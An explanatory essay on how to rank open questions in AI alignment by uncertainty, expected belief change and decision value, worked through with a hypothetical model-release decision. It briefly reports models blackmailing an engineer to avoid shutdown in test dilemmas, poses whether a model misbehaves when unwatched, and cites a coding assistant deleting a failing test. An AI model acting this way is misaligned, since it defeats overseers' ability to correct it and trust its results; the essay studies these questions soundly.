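# Ranking open questions in AI alignment by how much an answer would change beliefs and decisions

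## What a crux is and three ways to rank one

AI alignment researchers try to make artificial intelligence systems behave as people intend. They disagree a good deal about how dangerous advanced AI will be and which work would make it safer. When two of them try to pin down why they disagree, they often name cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change somebody's mind. They can name many more cruxes than anyone has time to study. Ranking cruxes means scoring each one by how much its answer would matter, and the resulting order depends heavily on what "matter" means.

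Suppose a developer has trained a new model that behaves well on all the developer's tests, but nobody knows whether it will behave as well in situations unlike the tests. The developer must either release the model next month or hold it back for more safety training, and can fund only one study before deciding.

This doubt is realistic. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic dealt with models that sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Training a model on scenarios very similar to the test reduced misbehaviour on the test but did not improve results on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, had a blackmail rate near zero but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models did. Training a model on conversations in which it advised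 users about dilemmas the users faced produced the same improvement on the test with about one twenty-eighth of the data, and better results on a broader assessment. A good test score is therefore compatible with either answer to the developer's question.

A single model's *alignment* is how closely its behaviour matches what people intend. A coding assistant that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the bug is misaligned in a small way. A *crux* is a question whose answer would change what a person believes or does about a larger question. "Does the good behaviour carry over to unfamiliar situations?" is a crux for the developer if a "no" would stop the release.

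The larger question is the *ultimate question*. For the developer, it might be whether this model will cause serious harm in its first year of use. Studies of AI risk usually pick a much bigger question. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) asked forecasters whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. It also gives an example from climate policy, where the ultimate question is whether climate change will kill or displace more than two billion people by 2100. A nearer question is what the average global temperature will be in 2040, and its answer would help forecast the answer to the ultimate question.

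A *prior probability* is the probability a person gives an outcome before learning the answer to a question, and an *updated probability* is the one they give afterwards. If the developer puts the chance of serious harm at 5% today, and would put it at 15% after watching the model fail in unfamiliar situations, the prior is 5% and the updated probability is 15%. A *conditional forecast* is a probability given on the assumption that some other event does or doesn't happen, such as "if the model fails the study, I'll say 15%." The event doesn't have to cause the outcome. An ambulance outside a house raises the probability that somebody inside is ill, but it didn't cause the illness.

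### Which disagreements a study can settle

The developer's question is an empirical crux because it can be answered, at least roughly, by observing what the model does in unfamiliar situations. Many arguments about AI depend on cruxes that aren't empirical.

Some disagreements depend on definitions. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, separate three things that researchers mean by an aligned system. It may be one that reliably does the tasks people give it, one that does not worsen harmful trends in society, or one that does not steer the world towards bad outcomes, in the extreme case by taking control from humans. Suppose a new training method makes a model state fewer falsehoods. A researcher using the first definition would say the model is now better aligned. A researcher worried about takeover may object that it has only become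 more competent, and so more dangerous if its aims are bad. The two could agree on every measurement of the model and still disagree about whether its alignment had improved.

Other disagreements come from differences in values. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded a company that makes AI companions, believes they can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman worries about their spread. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, compared interviews that the two gave on the same podcast and found that Huberman does not dispute Kuyda's evidence on loneliness. He prefers human company and doubts that comfort from an artificial partner is the good that matters, so a larger trial of the companions would not change his view.

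Koçak and colleagues used language models to break down what hundreds of podcast guests had said about AI into premises, and sorted the premises into facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, definitions and values. They then paired optimists with pessimists and looked for root disagreements, meaning those that would remain even if the pair settled everything else. On existential risk, roughly 85% of the root disagreements were empirical: 40.1% concerned cause and effect, 25.7% were forecasts and 19.0% were facts. Another 11.1% were about values, and the remaining 4% or so were about definitions.

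That figure warrants some care because the podcast leans towards science and technology and speakers often leave their values unsaid. The language models had to infer 42.5% of the value premises from the rest of the argument. Still, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought AI sceptics and concerned experts together for eight weeks in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, and also traced much of the disagreement between the two groups to different expectations about the long run.

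A question can also be empirical without being answerable soon. For example, Koçak and colleagues found that one root disagreement between the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy is whether AI capabilities will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace. Events will eventually settle this question, but the developer could not settle it with any study it could fund this month.

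A person can sincerely call a value question a crux, but research can't answer it, so it doesn't belong in a ranking of studies. Values matter instead when someone has to judge how bad each outcome of a decision would be.

### Three rankings

Say the developer has narrowed the list to three empirical questions. (The percentages are invented.)

- Does the model's good behaviour come mainly from the stories in its training data, or from the documents that set out principles? The developer has no idea, and says 50%.
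- Do rival companies' models share a particular dangerous tendency that this model lacks? The developer says 30%. A "yes" would make the developer much more worried about an AI catastrophe this century, though no more worried about this model.
- Does the model misbehave when it has real tools and sees no sign that anyone is watching? The developer says 10%, and would cancel the release if it were true.

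Ranking by *size of the uncertainty* puts the question about training data first. This score depends only on how unsure someone is about the answer, so it peaks at 50% and falls to zero as the probability nears 0% or 100%. It is easy to calculate and fits the natural instinct to study whatever one knows least about, but it does not take into account the ultimate question or any decision.

*Expected belief change* is how much learning the answer would move a person's forecast on the ultimate question, averaged over the possible answers and weighted by their probability. A shocking but extremely unlikely answer therefore adds little. If the ultimate question is whether AI causes a catastrophe this century, the question about rival companies probably ranks highest on this measure.

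*Decision value* is how much knowing the answer to a question beforehand would improve the expected outcome of a decision. For the release, the 10% question has the highest decision value because it is the only one of the three that could change what the developer does.

*The Value of Information in War*, a 2023 article from the organisation Probability Management, uses the example of a day with a 10% chance of heavy rain and a $500 suit that the rain would ruin. Walking to work in the suit carries an expected loss of $50. If a taxi that keeps the suit dry costs $100, it is worth taking only when the chance of heavy rain is above 20%, so the suit's owner walks.

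Now suppose the owner could find out whether the morning will be cloudy, which has a 50% chance. The chance of rain is 18% if it is cloudy and 2% if it is clear. Either answer moves the forecast by eight percentage points, which is a lot when the forecast starts at 10%. But the answer is worth nothing to the owner, who will walk either way because even 18% is below 20%.

A perfect forecast of the rain itself would change the owner's decision one time in ten. On those days the owner would take the taxi and save $400, the price of the suit less the fare. The rest of the time, the forecast would match what the owner expected and change nothing. Averaged over all days, the forecast is worth $40, even though the answer that changes the decision is unlikely.

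If the fare drops to $60, the question about clouds also has a value. The taxi now makes sense above a 12% chance of rain, so a cloudy morning changes the plan, and knowing about the clouds is worth $15 on average. Only the fare has changed, not the weather or anyone's uncertainty about it. A question has a decision value only relative to a particular choice with particular stakes, so somebody has to name the decision before scoring questions this way.

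Questions with 50:50 odds can still be worth studying. In *Identifying Decision-Relevant Uncertainty*, Runge (2020) recounts a case in which salmon managers could build artificial spawning channels or leave the fishery alone. Left alone, the fishery was worth $240 million. With the channels, it would be worth $564 million if the salmon responded well and $135 million if they did not, and the two outcomes were equally likely. Without knowing which would happen, the managers should build, for an expected $349.5 million. If they knew in advance, they would build only if the salmon would respond well, and the expected value would rise to $402 million. Knowing the answer was therefore worth $52.5 million. The even odds contributed to that value, but it arose because one of the two answers would have reversed the decision.

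Runge, who works for the US Geological Survey, calls this decision-relevant uncertainty. Decision-irrelevant uncertainty may affect how things turn out, but not which action is best. Uncertainty about the clouds is decision-irrelevant when the fare is $100.

### Two meanings of "value of information"

"Value of information" has two meanings in writing on this subject. The Forecasting Research Institute, which published both *Conditional Trees* and *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, uses it for how much an answer would change an individual's belief, on average. Decision analysts use it for how much an answer would improve a decision. Under the second meaning, an expert's report is worth zero if the decision would be the same whatever the report contained, as the lecture notes for *ECE 307*, a University of Illinois course on engineering decisions, explain. The same report could have a very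 high value under the first meaning if it would change someone's belief.

The institute has a reasonable case for its measure. McCaslin and colleagues want to know why people believe what they do and what would change their minds, and belief is the right thing to measure for that purpose. They also hope to help policymakers, but the measure is less closely tied to that goal. They argue that if the ultimate question bears on present policy, then events that would shift forecasts on it should matter to policy too. That seems right as a rule of thumb, but the calculation doesn't include specific policies or what is at stake in them, so a question can rank near the top even if no government would act differently depending on the answer.

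From here on, *expected belief change* means the forecasters' quantity and *decision value* means the analysts'. The term "value of information" appears only where a source uses it.

### Where the ideas came from

Both quantities relate to an older question of why anyone should gather evidence instead of acting on what they already believe. The statistician I. J. Good gave the best-known answer in "On the Principle of Total Evidence" (1967). Someone who looks at free evidence before choosing can always ignore it and do what they were going to do anyway, so by their own estimate, looking cannot make them worse off on average. If some possible result would lead them to a better choice, looking makes them better off on average. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points out that the philosopher Frank Ramsey anticipated Good in an unpublished note, as did the logician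 Janina Hosiasson in a 1931 paper that later writers mostly overlooked.

The argument holds only if the evidence is free and looking at it changes nothing else about the situation. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls the unrestricted conclusion "clearly false". The usual reply, as Wheeler summarises it, is that the apparent exceptions all hide some cost of learning. In the developer's case the costs are obvious, because a study takes staff and perhaps a month's delay. Good's result therefore gives the developer a reason to want the answer, but whether to run the study depends on how much the answer is worth.

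Statisticians had already taken two approaches on that point. In 1956 Dennis Lindley used Claude Shannon's theory of communication to derive a measure of how much an experiment can be expected to teach. He meant it for experiments whose object is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". Expected belief change resembles this measure. In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer instead set out to apply the theory of utility and subjective probability to practical sampling problems, where collecting data costs money and somebody has to act on the result. Ronald Howard of Stanford named this second approach in his 1966 paper "Information Value Theory".

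In *Changes in Utility as Information*, the statistician Morris DeGroot argued that the distinction between measures that use only probabilities and measures that also use somebody's preferences is less sharp than it looks. For example, a forecaster who is paid for accuracy decides only which probability to report, so an answer that is expected to improve the forecast is also expected to raise the forecaster's pay. Under some common scoring rules, the two gains are equal. But the developer has to decide whether to release the model or hold it back, and a forecast can change a lot without changing which option is better.

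## How to calculate the three scores

Suppose the developer values releasing the model at +10 if it is safe and −90 if it is unsafe, and values holding it back at 0, in units of its own choosing. The ultimate question is whether the model is unsafe, meaning that it would cause serious harm in its first year. The developer puts the chance of that at 6%, so the expected value of a release is 0.94 × 10 − 0.06 × 90 = 4. Since this is greater than 0, the developer releases the model if it gets no further information.

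Each extra percentage point of risk lowers the expected payoff of a release by 1, and the payoff reaches zero when the risk is 10%. That 10% is the *decision threshold*, the probability at which the best option changes. For any gain G and loss L, if doing nothing has a payoff of 0, the threshold is G / (G + L), which is 10 / 100 here.

The developer is considering three cruxes, with new invented numbers:

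- **A.** Does the good behaviour come mainly from the stories in the training data? The chance of a "yes" is 50%. The risk would become 8% after a "yes" and 4% after a "no".
- **B.** Is the model incapable of serious harm, whatever it tries to do? The chance of a "yes" is 35%. The risk would become 0% after a "yes" and 9.23% after a "no".
- **C.** Does the model misbehave when it has real tools and sees no sign that anyone is watching? The chance of a "yes" is 5%. The risk would become 20% after a "yes" and 5.26% after a "no".

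For a set of forecasts to be consistent, the average of the two updated forecasts, weighted by the chance of each answer, must equal the current forecast. This is why some of the numbers have odd decimals. For B, 0.35 × 0% + 0.65 × 9.23% = 6%. A developer whose updated forecasts averaged 9% would expect the answer to make them more worried, so they should already be more worried.

### Size of the uncertainty

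The size of the uncertainty is the *entropy* of the answer, a quantity from Shannon's theory of communication. If c is the probability of a "yes", then

H(c) = −c log₂ c − (1 − c) log₂(1 − c)

With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit, and a fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. The term −log₂ c measures how surprising a "yes" would be. For question C, a "yes" would carry 4.32 bits of surprise and a "no" only 0.07. A "yes" has a 5% chance, so the average surprise, or entropy, is 0.29 bits. Question A has an entropy of 1.00 bits and B has 0.93.

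Entropy is nearly flat around its peak. Every question with a probability between 35% and 65% scores at least 0.93, so small differences in this part of the ranking mean very little. Question A would still come first even if the risk were 6% after either answer.

### Expected belief change

This score needs a measure of how far one answer moves the forecast on the ultimate question. McCaslin and colleagues use the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. If u is the current forecast and v is the updated one, the divergence is

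D(v, u) = v log₂(v / u) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v) / (1 − u))

This score is zero when the forecast doesn't change and positive otherwise. The same change in percentage points scores higher near 0% or 100% than near 50%. For example, going from 6% to 8% scores 0.0047 bits, about four times as much as going from 50% to 52%.

Expected belief change is the average divergence over the possible answers:

expected belief change = c × D(v₁, u) + (1 − c) × D(v₀, u)

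where v₁ is the forecast after a "yes" and v₀ the forecast after a "no". For B, a "yes" scores 0.0893 bits and a "no" scores 0.0116, which gives 0.35 × 0.0893 + 0.65 × 0.0116 = 0.0388 bits. The same calculation gives 0.0052 for A and 0.0087 for C. C's "yes" would move the forecast further than any other answer on the list (0.1613 bits), but it has only a one-in-twenty chance.

There is a second way to get the same number, which is to calculate how much the entropy of the ultimate question falls on average:

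expected belief change = H(u) − c × H(v₁) − (1 − c) × H(v₀)

We can see why the two agree by writing the divergence as D(v, u) = −H(v) − v log₂ u − (1 − v) log₂(1 − u) and averaging it over the answers. By the consistency rule above, v₁ and v₀ average to u, so the last two terms average to −u log₂ u − (1 − u) log₂(1 − u), which is H(u). The average divergence is therefore H(u) minus the average of H(v).

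The fall in entropy and the divergence are equal only on average. If the answer to B is "yes", the developer becomes certain that the model is safe, and the entropy of the ultimate question falls by 0.327 bits, while the divergence is 0.089. If the answer is "no", the risk rises from 6% to 9.23%. That is closer to 50%, so the entropy *rises* by 0.117 bits, though the divergence is still positive at 0.012. The weighted averages are both 0.0388. McCaslin and colleagues mistakenly equate the two quantities for a single answer in a footnote, but this doesn't affect their scores, which are averages. Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, prove the general result. They also point out that a piece of news can increase entropy, so a fall in entropy is a poor measure of how much somebody learned from one answer.

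Running both calculations helps check an expert's numbers. Suppose the developer had said 15% instead of 9.23% for a "no" to B. The average divergence would be 0.080 bits, but the average fall in entropy would be −0.069 bits. A gap like that means the forecasts contradict each other.

Neither version is easy to compare between people, because somebody who is nearly certain about the ultimate question has little left to learn. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a man who puts the chance of extinction at one in a million. If his beliefs are consistent, he can give at most a one-in-a-thousand chance to ever learning something that raises his forecast to 0.1%. They therefore divide by the most that anyone with that forecast could gain, which is what they would gain by learning the answer to the ultimate question itself:

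percent of maximum = expected belief change / H(u)

At a risk of 6%, H(u) is 0.327 bits, so A scores 1.6%, B scores 11.8% and C scores 2.7%. Even the top question in the study of extinction risk averaged only 6.34% among superforecasters, generalists with strong forecasting records.

The score is sensitive to forecasts of exactly zero. If a "yes" to B lowered the forecast risk to 1% instead of 0%, and the forecast after a "no" changed to keep the average at 6%, B's expected belief change would drop from 0.0388 bits to 0.0222. Few people can tell a 1% risk from a 0% risk by introspection, but the difference accounts for over 40% of B's score.

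For a group, the score also depends on whether you average the forecasts before scoring or score each person and then average the scores. Suppose two forecasters both start at 6% and give A even odds. One would go to 8% after a "yes" and 4% after a "no", and the other would do the opposite. Each has an expected belief change of 0.0052 bits. But their average forecast stays at 6% whatever the answer, so averaging the forecasts first would give A a score of zero. McCaslin and colleagues score each person first, which makes sense if the aim is to find questions that would change individual minds.

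### Decision value

Decision value is the expected payoff of choosing after learning the answer, minus the expected payoff of choosing now. Let V(a, p) be the expected payoff of option a when the risk is p. Then

decision value = c × max V(a, v₁) + (1 − c) × max V(a, v₀) − max V(a, u)

where "max" means the payoff of whichever option is best at that risk. For the developer, V(release, p) = 10 − 100p and V(hold, p) = 0.

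After either answer to A, the risk is below 10% and the developer still releases. The expected payoffs are 2 and 6, which average to 4, the same as without the answer, so A's decision value is zero. B's decision value is also zero, because even a "no" leaves the risk at 9.23%. With C, a "yes" raises the risk to 20%, where a release has an expected payoff of −10. The developer then holds the model back and avoids that loss. This happens 5% of the time, so C's decision value is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5.

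If the developer could find out for certain whether the model is safe, it would release the model only if it were safe, for an expected value of 0.94 × 10 = 9.4. The expected value without this information is 4, so the information is worth 9.4 − 4 = 5.4. A crux that matters only because it bears on the model's safety can't be worth more than this.

| Question | Size of the uncertainty (bits) | Expected belief change (bits) | Percent of maximum | Decision value |
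|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: source of the good behaviour | 1.00 | 0.0052 | 1.6% | 0 |
| B: incapable of serious harm | 0.93 | 0.0388 | 11.8% | 0 |
| C: misbehaves when unwatched | 0.29 | 0.0087 | 2.7% | 0.5 |
| Ultimate question: unsafe | 0.33 | 0.3274 | 100% | 5.4 |

The three scores rank the cruxes differently. The order is A, B, C by size of the uncertainty and B, C, A by expected belief change. By decision value, C comes first, and A and B both score zero.

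The calculation is simpler when there are only two options. Frankel and Kamenica show that an answer has value only if it moves the forecast across the threshold, and that its value is then proportional to how far past the threshold the forecast lands. With a threshold of 50%, an answer that moves the forecast from 49% to 90% is worth a lot, while one that moves it from 51% to 90% is worth nothing.

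Real decisions often have more options and many uncertain quantities. Strong and Oakley (2013), in *An Efficient Method for Computing Single-Parameter Partial Expected Value of Perfect Information*, set out the standard formula, which in plain notation is

value of a perfect answer to X = E over X of (max over d of E(payoff of d, given X)) − max over d of E(payoff of d)

Here X is the uncertain quantity, d runs over the options, and E is an expected value. The calculation fixes one possible answer, averages each option's payoff over everything still unknown, and takes the highest average. It repeats this for every possible answer, averages the results, and subtracts the expected payoff of the best choice today. Health economists call the result the expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI). A real study of X can give a wrong result, so it is worth at most this much.

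Strong and Oakley apply the formula to an invented choice between two medical options with 19 uncertain inputs. One option had the higher expected benefit, but it came out ahead in only 54% of simulations. Learning the exact values of all 19 inputs would have been worth about £1,046, but for 13 of them, learning that input alone would have been worth less than a penny. A very uncertain decision can therefore depend on only a few questions, and most of the decision values in a list may be close to zero.

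These formulas assume that the decision maker is content to average the payoffs. A developer that would pay extra to avoid any chance of the −90 should first convert its payoffs into utilities that reflect this caution. It is then harder to compare questions about different decisions. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* compares two measures, the gain in expected utility from an answer and the most that the decision maker should pay for it. The two are guaranteed to rank questions about different decisions the same way only if utility is proportional to money. For example, suppose one department of an organisation can choose either nothing or a gamble with equal chances of winning and losing $1,000. Another can choose either a sure $1,000 or a gamble with a 90% chance of winning $2,000 and a 10% chance of losing $2,000. For a range of moderately cautious attitudes, learning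 how the first department's gamble would end gives the larger gain in expected utility, but the organisation should pay more to learn about the second's. The paper advises against comparing expected-utility gains between departments when attitudes to risk matter.

### How easily a zero changes

B's decision value is zero because a "no" leaves the risk at 9.23%, below the 10% threshold. Suppose the payoffs are +9 and −91 instead of +10 and −90. The threshold falls to 9%, so a "no" to B stops the release. At a risk of 9.23%, releasing has an expected payoff of −0.23, and avoiding that loss 65% of the time gives B a decision value of 0.15. B's score therefore depends on whether a safe release is worth 10 or 9, which hardly anyone could say with confidence.

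Changing the payoffs further, while keeping the difference between a good and a bad release at 100, rearranges the whole ranking.

| Payoff if safe / unsafe | Threshold | Choice without an answer | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5 / −95 | 5% | Hold back | 0.5 | 1.75 | 0 |
| +7 / −93 | 7% | Release | 0.5 | 1.45 | 0.65 |
| +9 / −91 | 9% | Release | 0 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
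| +10 / −90 | 10% | Release | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| +15 / −85 | 15% | Release | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

At a threshold of 5%, C is the question with no value. The developer is already holding the model back, and even the reassuring answer to C leaves the risk at 5.26%, which is still above the threshold. B is the most valuable question because a "yes" rules out the risk entirely.

An error in the forecast can distort the decision value just as an error in the payoffs can. If the developer's current estimate of the risk were 7% rather than 6%, and a "yes" to B still had a 35% chance and still meant no risk, then a "no" would raise the risk to 10.8%. B would then be worth 0.5 at the original payoffs, as much as C. So it seems sensible to record how far each answer falls from the threshold alongside the decision value. It would take a larger error to make A's answers matter than to make B's matter.

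Two questions that are worth nothing on their own can also be valuable together. Suppose the answers to A and B are independent, and that if the model is capable of serious harm, a "yes" to A doubles the risk compared with a "no". After a "no" to B, the risk is 12.3% if the answer to A is "yes" and 6.2% if it is "no". These numbers are consistent with the original forecasts for A and B. The developer would hold the model back in the 12.3% case, which has a 32.5% chance, so learning both answers is worth 0.75. That is more than C is worth, but anyone scoring the questions one at a time would have dropped both A and B.

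Expected belief change is much closer to additive here. Learning both answers scores 0.044 bits, almost exactly the sum of the separate scores. But this depends on how the questions are assumed to be related. McCaslin and colleagues make the same point about questions that combine several conditions. Separate forecasts for each condition aren't enough to calculate the value of the combination.

### When the decision is which forecast to report

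Expected belief change is also a decision value when the only decision is which probability to report. Borgonovo, Hazen and colleagues (2018) propose this interpretation in *Value of Information, Scoring Rules and Probabilistic Sensitivity Analysis*, for analysts who have to supply a forecast without knowing how anyone will use it. The analyst's options are the possible forecasts, and the payoff comes from a *scoring rule*, which awards points for a forecast once the outcome is known. A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe.

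The logarithmic rule is proper. It awards the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened, so a perfect forecast scores 0 and any other forecast scores less. If the developer reports its honest 6%, its expected score is −0.327 bits, the negative of the ultimate question's entropy. If it learns the answer to B first, it reports 0% after a "yes" and expects to score 0, and it reports 9.23% after a "no" and expects to score −0.444. The average, weighted by the probability of each answer, is −0.289, a gain of 0.0388 bits, which equals B's expected belief change.

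This explains why B can be valuable to a forecaster and worth nothing to the developer. A forecaster can adjust a report by any amount, so any answer that bears on the outcome is useful. Under a *strictly* proper rule, only the honest report gets the best expected score. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that for anyone who reports a full probability distribution under such a rule, an answer is worth zero only if it is statistically independent of the outcome. The developer has only two options, so many relevant answers may not change the choice.

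Giving the developer more options narrows the gap. Suppose it could also release the model to a small group of users, with a payoff of +6 if the model is safe and −34 if not. At a risk of 6%, a full release is still best. At 8% or 9.23%, the limited release is better, so A is now worth 0.4 and B is worth 1.0, while C remains at 0.5. This ranking matches the one by expected belief change, but only because of the payoffs chosen for the limited release.

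According to Skyrms in *The Value of Knowledge*, an unpublished note by Ramsey from the 1920s deals with an extreme version of this case. The decision maker sets something like a dial, and the best setting shifts smoothly with the probability of some proposition. Ramsey then considers learning a different fact, which matters only because it changes that probability. Such a fact is effectively a crux, and he found that learning it always has positive value unless it is irrelevant to the proposition.

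Frankel and Kamenica connect the two scores in another way. Suppose someone faces many yes-or-no decisions about the same ultimate question, each with its own threshold and all with the same total stakes. An answer's total value over these decisions equals its expected belief change, up to a constant factor that depends on the unit, if the number of decisions with threshold r is proportional to 1 / (r(1 − r)). This expression is about 101 at a threshold of 1%, 11 at 10% and 4 at 50%. So a decision with a 1% threshold counts about 25 times as much toward expected belief change as one with a 50% threshold.

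This is a decent argument for a funder to rank by expected belief change when many people will use the research it funds. The funder doesn't know everyone's threshold, and for catastrophic risks many thresholds are plausibly low. The argument doesn't apply to the developer, which has one decision to make and knows roughly where its threshold is.

It also shows that the logarithmic rule is a choice. Frankel and Kamenica show that if all thresholds were equally common, the corresponding rule would be the quadratic or *Brier* score, which penalises a forecast by the square of its distance from the outcome. The value of an answer is then the average squared change in the forecast. This often produces the same order, as it does for A, B and C, but a fourth question, D, is an exception. D has a 1% chance of a "yes", which would raise the risk to 60%, while a "no" would lower it to 5.45%. B scores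 higher than D under the logarithmic rule (0.0388 bits to 0.0154) but lower under the quadratic rule (0.0019 to 0.0029). Most of B's logarithmic score comes from moving the forecast all the way to 0%, where the logarithmic rule puts most of its weight.

When the ultimate question asks for a quantity, such as a date, the ranking also depends on what the forecaster has to report. In an example by Borgonovo and colleagues, the time until a critical event depends on two uncertain rates. If an analyst reports only the average time and is scored quadratically, the second rate matters 19% more than the first. If the analyst instead reports the whole distribution of possible times and is scored by a rule suited to distributions, the second rate matters about 11% less than the first.

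### Why free information cannot hurt, and when it can

Good's argument about free evidence explains why none of the decision values above is negative.

Let a* be the option that is best without the answer. After any answer k, with updated forecast vₖ, the decision maker can still choose a*, so the best option after k satisfies

max V(a, vₖ) ≥ V(a*, vₖ)

If we multiply both sides by the probability of k and sum over all the answers, the left side becomes the expected payoff of choosing after learning the answer. The right side becomes V(a*, u), the expected payoff of choosing a* now, because the updated forecasts average to the current one. The decision value is the left side minus the right side, so it can't be negative. It is zero exactly when a* remains at least as good as every other option after every answer with nonzero probability.

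Skyrms shows the same result by graphing the expected payoff of the best option against the probability. For the developer, the graph falls from 10 at no risk to 0 at a risk of 10%, then stays flat. A straight line joins the points on the graph for the forecasts after a "yes" and after a "no". The decision value is the vertical gap between this line and the graph at the current forecast. For A and B, there is no gap because both points lie on the same sloping stretch. For C, there is a gap because the points lie on either side of the bend.

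If the staff time and delay from a study of C amounted to a loss of 0.6, the developer would do better without the study. Such losses are simple to subtract, but the proof's other assumptions are easier to overlook.

One assumption is that getting the information changes only the decision maker's beliefs. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment and checks that it is dry by lighting it, which uses it up. In Schwarz's example, someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography could first read a summary that names the villain. The summary is free, but it spoils the novel, so the better-informed choice is worse.

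Other people's reactions can also make the assumption false. Suppose a rival hears about the developer's study of C and rushes out a competing product, so that a safe release now pays 9 instead of 10. The developer would still hold the model back after a "yes" and release it after a "no", but its expected payoff is only 3.6, compared with 4 without the study. The study has a decision value of −0.4, even though it was free and its answer was correct. Good's result applies to a single decision maker whose surroundings don't respond to what they choose to learn, and AI developers with competitors are often not in that position.

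Schwarz constructs a purer case, in which a reliable predictor has put less money in two boxes if it expected the chooser to look out of the window before choosing. The view has nothing to do with the money, but looking is evidence that the predictor expected it and that the boxes therefore contain less. Schwarz's chooser, who thinks there is a 50% chance that the predictor expected them to look, does better on average by not looking.

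The proof also relies on a particular theory of choice. *Evidential decision theory* ranks an action by how good it would be to learn that one had taken it, including what that reveals about things the action can't affect. Skyrms uses Newcomb's problem to show that Good's result fails under this theory. A player can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. A fairly accurate predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the player to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the player to take both. A player who follows evidential decision theory would normally take only the closed box, but would refuse a free look inside it first. After looking, the player would take both boxes, since that is better by $1,000 whatever the closed box contains, and being someone who ends up taking both is evidence that the closed box is empty.

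The assumption most likely to fail inside an organisation is that whoever receives the answer will use it well. Skyrms notes that the decision maker has to be certain in advance of updating correctly and then choosing the best option. Suppose the developer's board would cancel the release after any bad news. A "yes" to A, which has a 50% chance, would raise the risk to 8%, but a release would still have an expected payoff of 2. The board would cancel anyway and lose that payoff, so learning the answer to A has a value of −1 for this developer.

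## Naming the decision that an answer could change

Before scoring a question by decision value, somebody has to describe the decision. For the developer's release, a sufficient record might be:

- The chief executive decides, on the advice of a safety committee.
- The options are to release the model or hold it back for more training.
- A release pays +10 if the model is safe and −90 if it isn't. Holding back pays 0.
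- The decision is due in four weeks.
- With no new evidence, the chief executive will release.

The first line matters because the threshold depends on who makes the choice. If the committee only advises, a study that changes the committee's mind but not the chief executive's won't change the release decision.

A good question may not be worth studying if the answer would arrive after the deadline. Suppose a study of question C, whether the model misbehaves when unwatched, takes six weeks. The developer would have to postpone the release by two weeks, and the loss from the delay could easily exceed the 0.5 that the answer is worth.

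The last line is the easiest to get wrong, because decision value is the gain over the *best* choice on current evidence, which may not be the choice the decider is about to make. Suppose the developer habitually holds back any model with a risk above 5.5%, although its own payoffs favour a release at 6%. A study of C that led to a release after a "no" would appear to be worth 4.5. But 4 of that comes from releasing a model that the developer should have released anyway, and it could have gained that 4 without the study by checking its payoffs.

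### Where the threshold comes from

The developer's 10% threshold came from the formula G / (G + L), where G is the gain from going ahead if the model is safe and L is the loss if it is unsafe. The formula follows from comparing the two options. If p is the probability that the model is unsafe, going ahead is better on average when

(1 − p) × G > p × L

which rearranges to p < p*, where

p* = G / (G + L)

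G and L are differences between the two options, so the payoff from holding back doesn't have to be zero. If holding back a safe model would mean losing customers to a rival, that loss adds to G and raises the threshold.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of L to G. A loss 9 times the benefit gives a threshold of 10%, 99 times gives 1%, and 999 times gives 0.1%. This helps people who can't put a number on a disaster but can say whether it would be closer to a hundred or a thousand times as bad as a cancelled launch. The formula also works backwards, so anyone who knowingly releases a model at a 6% risk is treating the loss as less than about 16 times the benefit.

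Many decisions about AI concern a precaution that reduces a risk without removing it. If the precaution costs K and would prevent a fraction r of a harm H, it is worth taking when p × r × H > K, so

p* = K / (r × H)

This is the same formula, with K as the benefit of skipping the precaution when there is no danger and rH − K as the loss from skipping it when there is. Halving the precaution's effectiveness doubles the threshold. A study of whether a safety measure works can therefore change a decision by moving the threshold, even if nobody's forecast of the danger changes. A ranking by expected belief change about the danger could miss that study.

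### Decisions of degree

Some decisions have no threshold. Suppose a funder has $10 million to split between research on misaligned models and research on people misusing models. Let θ be the percentage for misalignment that would turn out best, and x the percentage the funder picks. Under *quadratic loss*, the cost of a wrong split grows with the square of the error:

loss = k × (x − θ)²

The funder does best by choosing its average estimate of θ, which leaves an expected loss of k times the variance of θ. If it first learns the answer to some question, it can choose its updated average instead. The expected loss falls by k times the variance that the answer removes, and by the law of total variance this equals

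decision value = k × variance of the updated estimate

Suppose the funder's current estimate is 50%, and being ten points off would waste $100,000, so k is $1,000 per squared point. One question is whether attackers will mostly use models that anyone can download. The funder gives this even odds, and the answer would move its estimate to 55% or 45%. The variance is 25, so the answer is worth $25,000. Another question is whether models already conceal their aims from testers, which the funder thinks is 10% likely. A "yes" would move the estimate to 77% and a "no" to 47%, so the variance is 81 and the answer is worth $81,000.

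Here the funder can correctly rank questions by how much their answers would reduce uncertainty about the best split. Ranking them by how unsure the funder is of each answer would still give the wrong order. Any shift in the estimate has some value, but a small shift has very little. An answer that moved the estimate by one point either way would be worth $1,000, which is probably less than it would cost to find.

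Quadratic loss is a reasonable approximation for splitting a budget because each extra dollar in one area usually achieves less than the one before. The total benefit then rises to a smooth peak at the best split, and near that peak the shortfall grows roughly with the square of the distance from it. If returns didn't diminish, the funder should put everything into whichever area looked better, and the split would become a threshold decision. The approximation can also fail far from the peak, for example if one area needs a minimum sum to achieve anything.

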